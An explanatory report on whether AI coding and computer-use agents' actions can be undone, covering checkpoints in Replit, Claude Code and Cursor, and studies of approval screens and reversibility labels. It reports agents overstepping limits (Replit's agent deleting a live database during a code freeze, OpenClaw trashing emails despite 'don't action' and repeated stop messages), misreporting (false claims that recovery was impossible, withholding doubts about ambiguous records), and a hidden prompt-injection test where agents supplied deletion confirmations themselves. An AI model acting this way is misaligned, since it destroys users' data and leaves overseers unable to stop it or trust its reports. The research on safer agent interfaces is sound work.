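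In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, where people create software by instructing an AI agent. He had been working with the agent for nine days, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. During a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, the agent deleted the app's live database of executive contacts.

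According to LatestLY, Lemkin posted on X on 18 July that the agent had told him that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, that restoring this one was impossible, and that it had destroyed every version. He then added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis confirmed that checkpoints had reversed the deletion and said the agent had "hallucinated" that restoring the data was impossible, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that it had backups and a one-click restore. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", though Lemkin himself credited the rollback.

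The agent led Lemkin to underestimate what could be undone. The Stack wrote that he seemed to believe the agent's answer, and pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse. He recovered the data anyway. Even after the correction, California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* still described Lemkin as having "no ability to roll back the changes", while also quoting Masad on the backups.

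A language model can use only what it learned in training and the information it is given, so an agent may lack accurate information about the product it runs in, even though people might expect it to have it. To address this, Replit made its agent search the company's documentation before answering. This should help if the documentation is clear and kept up to date, since the correct answer can change.

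After the incident, Replit began separating the development database, which developers use for experiments, from the live one. As of May 2026, Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explained that a rollback doesn't change either database by default. Users can include the development database, but have to restore the live one through a separate procedure. The agent's claim that rollback didn't cover the live database was false in July 2025 and would have been true in May 2026, although the data would still have been recoverable. A user who remembered only that rollback had saved Lemkin's database would now overestimate what it does.

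### What a checkpoint leaves out

Replit's page on checkpoints could mislead a hurried reader. It opens with the promise that "you never have to worry about losing your work" and calls a checkpoint a "complete snapshot" that includes the database, but the exceptions come further down.

Other coding agents have different exceptions. Anthropic's September 2026 documentation describes those of Claude Code. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, described its checkpoints more briefly in July 2025 and may have changed them since.

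| Agent | What a rollback restores | What it leaves as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files that the agent changed with its editing tools, and the conversation | Most changes made by typed commands, most edits by helper agents, most edits made outside the session, and linked files |
| Replit | Project files, settings and the conversation, plus the development database if the user selects it | The live database |
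| Cursor | The agent's changes to the code | The user's own edits |

The exception for typed commands matters most for deletions, because an agent can delete a file by running `rm` instead of using an editing tool. The user may see both as the agent changing a file. Claude Code's rewind menu would list the prompt that led to the deletion, but choosing it would not restore the file.

A rollback can leave a project in a state it was never in before. In its guide for developers who build their own agents, Anthropic explains that rewinding doesn't undo a typed command's changes to a file unless an editing tool had also modified that file. Suppose an agent uses its editing tool on a price list, then runs one command that changes "pounds" to "euros" in both the price list and an invoice template. Rewinding to the start returns the price list to pounds but leaves the invoice template in euros.

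Claude Code also limits how long users can restore files from its checkpoints. It keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. It warns users when a restore skips linked files.

Tabnine, another maker of coding tools, excludes typed commands too. Its agent creates automatic checkpoints during the pause for approval, so it makes none when the user has switched off approval prompts. Someone might switch off the prompts because they expect to roll back any mistake, and so lose the automatic checkpoints.

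These limits are design choices. Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, takes a checkpoint before running certain destructive commands, including `rm` and `git reset`. It takes at most one per folder in each turn, so a user may be able to return to the state before the agent started work but not to a point halfway through. A program that deletes files without using those commands might also not trigger a checkpoint. A person who switches between these agents could carry over a belief that was true of the first agent but is false of the second, as the messaging app users did.

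A checkpoint also can't take back a message or payment once it has been sent. Software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw, the open-source agent from the student study, access to his messages. It sent more than 500 to random contacts, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Apple's two-minute limit on unsending would have left him little time to retract them. In *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, Landymore mentions an OpenAI researcher who reported losing $450,000 when an OpenClaw agent gave away all the tokens in its cryptocurrency wallet.

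### Do users misread checkpoints?

Researchers don't appear to have tested whether users know what a checkpoint covers. Complaints on Cursor's forum offer some clues, though it can be hard to tell whether a complaint stems from a user's mistaken belief or a software fault.

In *First class support for temporary changes*, Noam_Kleiner asked for a way to try out changes and then discard them. Cursor's staff replied that checkpoints already did this. A user objected that checkpoints were unreliable and sometimes reverted only some of the changes, especially after someone had edited the same files by hand. Cursor's documentation warns that checkpoints don't track manual edits. The user may have expected too much, or the feature may have failed to undo even the agent's own changes.

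A user in another thread may have underestimated what could be recovered. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported losing all uncommitted changes during an agent session and asked whether checkpoints were responsible. Staff answered that checkpoints are separate from Git and that the cause seemed to be a bug. They added that the changes should be recoverable, because `git stash` sets work aside instead of destroying it. Their reply doesn't show whether the recovery worked.

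Many threads from July to September 2026 have titles such as "Revert changes not actually reverting" and "Restore checkpoint missing". Most of these titles suggest software faults, but one suggests a misunderstanding. The user complained that an "Undo all" button changed the files on disk, and had apparently expected it only to dismiss the agent's review. Like the reviews of cryptocurrency wallets, the forum can't show how common any of these problems are.

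### An inbox full of deletions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of what followed.

The agent began removing emails in bulk. One of its commands included the note "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was working on and shut down its processes.

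Yue had tested the same routine on a small inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary to save space. She said the summary left out her instruction. Yan opens the study of permission rules with this case to show that software may not enforce a written instruction and that a person may intervene too late.

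Stopping the agent also depended on knowing how it worked. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message containing only the word "stop". None of the messages in the screenshot consisted of that word alone. A person who approves an agent's plan because they expect to interrupt it if it goes wrong is relying on a belief about how to stop the agent, which is separate from any belief about undo.

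The emails were probably recoverable. The agent reported that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", and the commands in the screenshot were for Gmail. Archiving in Gmail only removes a message from the inbox. Users can restore trashed messages for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. The extra 25 days in which an administrator can restore emails wouldn't have helped Yue, because this was a personal account.

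Getting the messages back might still have taken some work. Yue would have had to separate the emails the agent trashed from any she had trashed herself, and find the ones it had archived among older archived mail. None of the accounts cited here mentions whether she tried.

People discussing the case often spoke as if the loss were complete. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that Yue's agent had "deleted her entire inbox" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Yue compared her dash to the computer to defusing a bomb, though she may have thought the emails could be recovered and hurried only to avoid having to sort through hundreds of them.

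The agent's later answer to Yue is another reason to be careful about what agents report. When she asked whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If compaction had removed the instruction, as Yue believed, the agent may have known about it only from her question. OpenClaw may therefore have been wrong about its own past, but its answer sounded like first-hand knowledge, as did the Replit agent's false claim about its product.

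Yue at least saw the deletions as they happened. If the agent had worked overnight and reported only that the inbox was tidy, she would have had no reason to look in the trash.

### Acting more and telling little

An agent that believes an action can be undone may take it when it would otherwise have asked the user first. This could be sensible if the agent then tells the user what it assumed. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents disclose these assumptions.

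They start from the claims that a request takes for granted. Someone who asks an agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that only one reservation fits. If there are two, the agent could cancel the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may carry out an action *a* only if every such claim φ meets at least one of three conditions:

σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ *Q*ₐ ∩ *V*ₐ, or φ ∈ *D*ₐ

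Here φ is the set of situations in which the claim is true, and σ is the set of situations that fit what the agent has seen. The first condition means that the evidence shows the claim to be true. The second means that the agent asked the user about it (*Q*ₐ) and the user decided in favour of the action (*V*ₐ). The third means that the agent tells the user about the doubt while they can still undo the action. By this standard, cancelling a reservation and then mentioning the second one is acceptable only if the user can restore the booking.

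The researchers gave agents 16 kinds of task, such as cancelling a booking. In each task, two records matched the user's description equally well. The agent could search the records, open one and carry out the action. In the main experiment, the action tool's description warned that the action was permanent. For 13 of the agents, the researchers repeated some of the tests with an action that the agent could reverse "at any time" using another tool. They ran each agent 80 times in each version.

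The effect of reversibility depended on what the agent could see:

- In one version, the search listed both matching records, but the user had first asked for the same action on a different, clearly identified record. Four of the 13 agents acted more often on the ambiguous request when the action was reversible, by 21 to 44 percentage points.
- In another, the search returned only the first match, and its description warned of this limit. Three agents acted more often, by 29 to 38 points.

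The other agents didn't necessarily ignore reversibility. In the second version, nine of the 13 acted in at least 94% of runs even when the action was permanent, so their rate could hardly rise when it was reversible. For those nine, the more worrying result may be that warning them the action was permanent rarely stopped them.

Zhao and colleagues measured disclosure in a third version, in which the search reported two matching records but showed only one. Twelve agents acted on the visible record often enough for their disclosure to be assessed. Eleven of them told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The undo tool was available, but a user who was told only that the agent had cancelled the reservation would have had no reason to ask for it.

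In the $5 example, missing half of the agent's errors was enough to turn a sensible approval into a losing one. Something similar could happen to a user who relies on the agent's reports if it mentions its doubts only half the time, unless the user finds the errors some other way.

Disclosure can also come too late to help the user. When the action was permanent, one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after carrying out the action.

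Under a simple rule, an agent counted as having told the user if its final message named both records or contained a word such as "two", "both" or "another". This could miss an unusually worded disclosure, or count a message that used "another" for some other reason. The rule also didn't require the agent to say that the action was reversible, so a user who learned about the second reservation might still have thought the cancellation was final, much as Lemkin could have given up on his database.

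The newest models in the study did not take the undo test. When the action was permanent and the search reported a second match, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra opened the other record every time and never acted without asking. They might be more careful with reversible actions too, or they might see less need to ask about them. They did act when the search returned one record with no sign of another, but in that case they had no reason to tell the user they were unsure.

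A second experiment added another customer with the same name and postcode to 87 simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop. When the search returned only the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed that person's account in 23% of conversations, for example by cancelling an order. In 19% they did so without first questioning whether they had the right account. Two of the newest models, tested on 40 of the tasks, changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

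If an agent cancels the wrong customer's order, the shop might be able to reinstate it before anyone notices. But the customer whose order was cancelled was not part of the conversation, and the customer who asked for a cancellation might believe the agent had done it. Neither would know to complain until a parcel failed to arrive or an unwanted one turned up.

Some companies try to make sure that a person finds out when an agent makes a mistake. CJ Combs, a consultant, told IT Brew about an agent that updates job records for a cleaning company and could overwrite a good record with a bad one. Combs added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary store. If it spots signs of overwriting, it alerts an employee, who can undo the change, but the employee still depends on that agent to notice the mistake.

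## Which interfaces help people judge reversibility?

Software can protect people from their mistakes in four main ways, and each relies on the user knowing something different:

| Approach | What the user has to know |
|---|---|
| A warning before the action | What the action will do, and whether they could reverse it |
| An undo command afterwards | That something went wrong, and that undo covers it and still works |
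| A delay during which they can cancel | That the action is a mistake, before the delay runs out |
| A label showing what can be restored, by whom and until when | Whether they would notice a mistake by the deadline, and whether to trust the label |

Only the label shows people whether an action is reversible before they decide to take it. An Undo link also shows that deleting an email is reversible, but it appears only after someone has deleted the email.

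### The case for undo over warnings

The usual argument against warnings is that people stop reading them. The interface designer Jef Raskin observed that people who often see questions such as "Do you really want to empty your trash?" come to click OK automatically, even when they should click Cancel (Salon, 2000). Platt's *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* (2005) compares confirmation boxes to the boy who cried wolf.

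Raskin's son Aza developed the argument in 2007 in "Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo", published in *A List Apart*. Someone who closes documents all day learns to close and click OK in a single movement, before they can think. A more prominent warning only makes them want to dismiss it faster. Forcing people to pay attention doesn't work well either. The game Guild Wars made players type a character's name before deleting it, but Aza Raskin argued that this made them concentrate on typing instead of on whether they wanted to lose the character. He concluded that software should let people undo the damage, since they will always make some mistakes.

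Platt and Aza Raskin argued from experience and ran no experiments. Later research supports their point about habit but not their claim that no warning works. Studies cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found that people accept familiar-looking consent boxes without much thought, and that how well a warning works depends strongly on its design.

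When an AI agent operates the software, a warning may never reach a person. Yao and colleagues tested a tool that would delete a note only if the request included a confirmation setting. In the text the agent would read, they hid an instruction to delete an extra note. The agent tried to follow this instruction 169 times, and in 127 of those attempts it supplied the confirmation itself, although the hidden text hadn't mentioned the setting.

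### Where undo isn't enough

Readers of Aza Raskin's essay pointed out that undo is hard to design for documents that several people edit, and that delaying emails would annoy anyone with urgent business. One reader had just scrolled too far on a phone and deleted a contact, with no warning or undo, and wrote that even a warning is better than nothing.

For some actions, the only protection is to ask the user first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent reading a secret, which can't be undone. The researchers analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the reports where they could tell whether the harm was recoverable, 40% described a total or partial loss that nobody could repair. People are more likely to report serious losses, so the figure for all agent mistakes is probably lower.

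Designers can sometimes replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where the task allows, and ask for confirmation before an irreversible step. For example, an agent could leave an email in the drafts folder for the user to send.

### Holding changes back

*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of delay: a fixed period, a period that the software calculates, and a wait until someone responds. Gmail's Undo Send uses a fixed period, which helps people who notice a mistake within seconds but would not help someone whose agent sends emails overnight. Software could calculate longer delays for actions that are harder to reverse, but it would need the same facts as a label that shows how reversible an action is.

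Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's edits and deletions separate from the original files until the user accepts them. The agent sees the changed files, so it can keep working, and the user can review everything at the end. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less. But a user could click OK on the final list of changes out of habit.

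*Shall We Approve?* (2026) shows how much depends on somebody using undo. Agents did 102 runs of dangerous tasks in YoloFS with nobody approving their commands. Three of the 66 runs in which they reversed something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which they reversed nothing. Agents may have reversed the mistakes that were easiest to spot, so these figures don't show how much harm undo prevented. But more than a third of all runs ended in harm even though undo was available.

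### Rewriting "Delete 214 items?"

Suppose that on 5 December an agent is tidying an office worker's OneDrive folder, which three colleagues also use, and asks "Delete 214 items?" The worker can't tell from this whether the files will go to a recycle bin, how long they will stay there or who else will lose them. Using the rules for work accounts described earlier, a precise prompt could read:

> Move 214 files from "Client photos" to your recycle bin?
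>
> You can restore them until 8 March, unless you empty the bin first. Three colleagues will also lose these files and won't be able to restore them.
>
> [Move to recycle bin] [Keep files]

If the agent were instead about to run `rm` on the worker's laptop, the same vague question would need a different replacement:

> Permanently delete 214 files from this laptop?
>
> They won't go to the trash. You can restore 209 of them from last night's backup. Nobody can restore the other five, which you created today.
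>
> [Delete 209, keep 5] [Delete all] [Keep all]

This version turns a decision about 214 files into a decision about five. It also removes the need to know what `rm` does.

To write either prompt, the software has to look up who owns the folder, how long the bin keeps files or what the backup contains. Current agents often show only the proposed command. As Zhong and colleagues point out, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but users can't tell from it what the script will do to their files. A system like YoloFS could run the script first, hold back its changes and then describe them.

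No published study seems to have tested prompts like these. The closest evidence is the Bochum messaging experiment. In it, 80% of people judged deletion correctly in WhatsApp, which spelled out the choice, compared with 49% in Skype, which didn't.

### Explaining a deletion

In *ExD*, Ramokapane and Rashid (2023) propose "explainable deletion", in which software explains what it will delete, how, when and why, who is involved, and where the data or controls are. They illustrate the idea with a sample screen for permanently deleting a cloud account, but didn't test it with users.

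In one of their examples, a WhatsApp user who chooses "Delete for me" can no longer delete that message for everyone, because it has disappeared from the user's phone. A label could easily leave out this lost option, but would need to mention it as well as what happens to the message.

In another example, from 2014, Dropbox user Jan Čurn tried to free space on his computer by stopping some folders from synchronising. The Dropbox program crashed, and when it restarted it treated the files as deleted and removed them from the server. Čurn lost 8,343 photos and videos, and noticed about two months later, after the recovery window had closed. He needed a message after the deletion telling him how many files had gone and how long he had to restore them. No approval prompt could have helped, because he hadn't asked to delete anything.

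Ramokapane and Rashid warn that explanations can overwhelm people. They recommend making explanations short and skippable, and leaving out anything that doesn't help users decide. The OneDrive prompt follows this advice by giving the deadline for recovery without explaining how Microsoft stores deleted files.

### Four approval screens and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people judge an agent's requests. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

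Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four approval screens and judged 12 requests. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
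| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts around their effect may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimated that organising them this way reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

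The study didn't test judgments of reversibility. Some of the requests were probably irreversible, since raw data can't be taken back once an auditor has seen it. But the researchers didn't classify the requests by reversibility, and none of the screens was designed to show whether an action could be undone. "Unsafe" meant that a request broke the user's restriction, so a participant could refuse it without thinking about recovery. The results suggest that people use relevant facts when a prompt supplies them, so it's plausible that they would also use facts about recovery.

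Those facts can also depend on what the agent did earlier. If it deletes some old backups to save space and asks an hour later to delete the original files, the second request would look safe to someone who thought the backups still existed. A screen that combined the two steps could prevent that mistake, although it might fail with longer chains of events. When a violation depended on several linked steps, participants approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the log and seven of 30 with the organised screen.

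The better screens also have drawbacks, which matter more when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe and people approve requests at the same rates as in the study. For every 100 requests, the organised screen would prevent about 0.3 unsafe approvals compared with the short description, but people would refuse about six more harmless requests and spend nearly half an hour longer deciding. That could be worthwhile if the unsafe action would permanently destroy a company's records, but it would hardly be worthwhile if the action would move a few files to the trash.

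### Marking what rollback can't fix

*Task-State Governance* describes TaskVM, a system that shows what the user wants changed, what must stay the same and what the applications currently display. If someone postpones a meeting, for example, TaskVM can list the new date alongside a flight booking that the agent must leave alone.

When the user asks for a rollback, a dialog previews which completed steps TaskVM would restore or replay. It also flags effects that TaskVM can't automatically compensate for. Badges mark irreversible items, such as a completed payment, as locked.

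TaskVM's designers tested it with 37 people, mostly students and researchers, who supervised an agent through both TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface. The participants saw recordings of the agent's work, so its performance was the same in both. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat (p = 0.005), and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36 (p = 0.003). Eleven people used rollback a total of 17 times with TaskVM, while two people used it a total of four times with chat. Most of the TaskVM rollbacks were in tasks that didn't need one.

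The evidence that people understood more is weaker. They correctly answered 85% of questions about the task's state with TaskVM and 73% with chat, but only eight people answered questions in both conditions, and the difference between their scores wasn't statistically significant. If people trust an interface more without understanding the task better, they could become less careful.

The designers compared whole interfaces, so the results don't show whether the irreversibility marks helped. Testing that would require comparing TaskVM with and without the marks. Fourteen participants later returned to try TaskVM with a live agent on tasks of their own, but they didn't try another interface for comparison.

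In separate automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in only four of the six trials that required it. A rollback can therefore fail even when an action is reversible in principle.

### When a label is wrong

A "reversible" label is useful because it lets people approve an action without examining it closely. If the label is wrong, they give less scrutiny to an action they can't undo.

The $5 example from earlier shows how accurate a label would need to be. Someone who trusts the label and skips the check gains $4.80 on average if the label is right and loses $15 if it is wrong. Someone who always spends $1 on checking gains $4, assuming they can correct any mistake they find for free. If *w* is the share of "reversible" labels that are wrong, skipping the check pays only when

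4.80(1 − *w*) − 15*w* > 4,

which means that *w* must be below about 4%. Existing tool labels may not be accurate enough. Waghmare and Sufi could compare hints for 98 of the tools that their draft registry classes as irreversible, and ten of those had a read-only hint.

Reversibility labels would be more reliable if software had to check the facts behind them. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, software can classify a file edit as restorable from a saved copy only after confirming that the copy was saved. If saving fails, the edit goes in the stricter class. Labels can also mark cases as unknown. Hossain and colleagues' software for checking agents' actions reports "unknown" when it lacks evidence. In tests, it detected 107 of 120 violations, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. Hossain and colleagues say the next step is to show people deliberately wrong summaries and measure whether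 they notice.

### How many prompts remain

Even perfect labels might leave people with too many prompts. Waghmare and Sufi counted how many approval prompts different rules would have triggered in 1,209 harmless agent runs recorded for two earlier benchmarks. Their own rule requires approval for actions that are compensable, hard to recover or irreversible. The rule also classifies most actions that could send data outside as irreversible once the agent has read any data. It would have triggered 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes.

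The 1,904 prompts amount to about one for every five actions. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. Saving copies of files before the agent added to them would have removed one prompt, because only one of those additions met the conditions for a saved copy.

The extra caution did catch more attacks. In 29 other runs, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action by which an attack had succeeded. Their rule would have asked before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for the simple rule. All 11 additional cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. A rule that asked only about high-severity actions would have cut the prompts in harmless runs to 1,087, but it would have asked before only nine of the 29 actions. These counts don't measure whether a person would have given the right answer.

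Yao and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they paired 25 applications with a sample of destructive tools. By default, 60.7% of the pairs let the tool run without anyone's approval. If every application asked for approval before running any tool that the tool's developer hadn't marked as read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%. But among harmless tools that an automated search had wrongly flagged as possibly destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Someone who sees that many needless prompts could easily develop the habit Jef Raskin described and click OK even on a permanent deletion.
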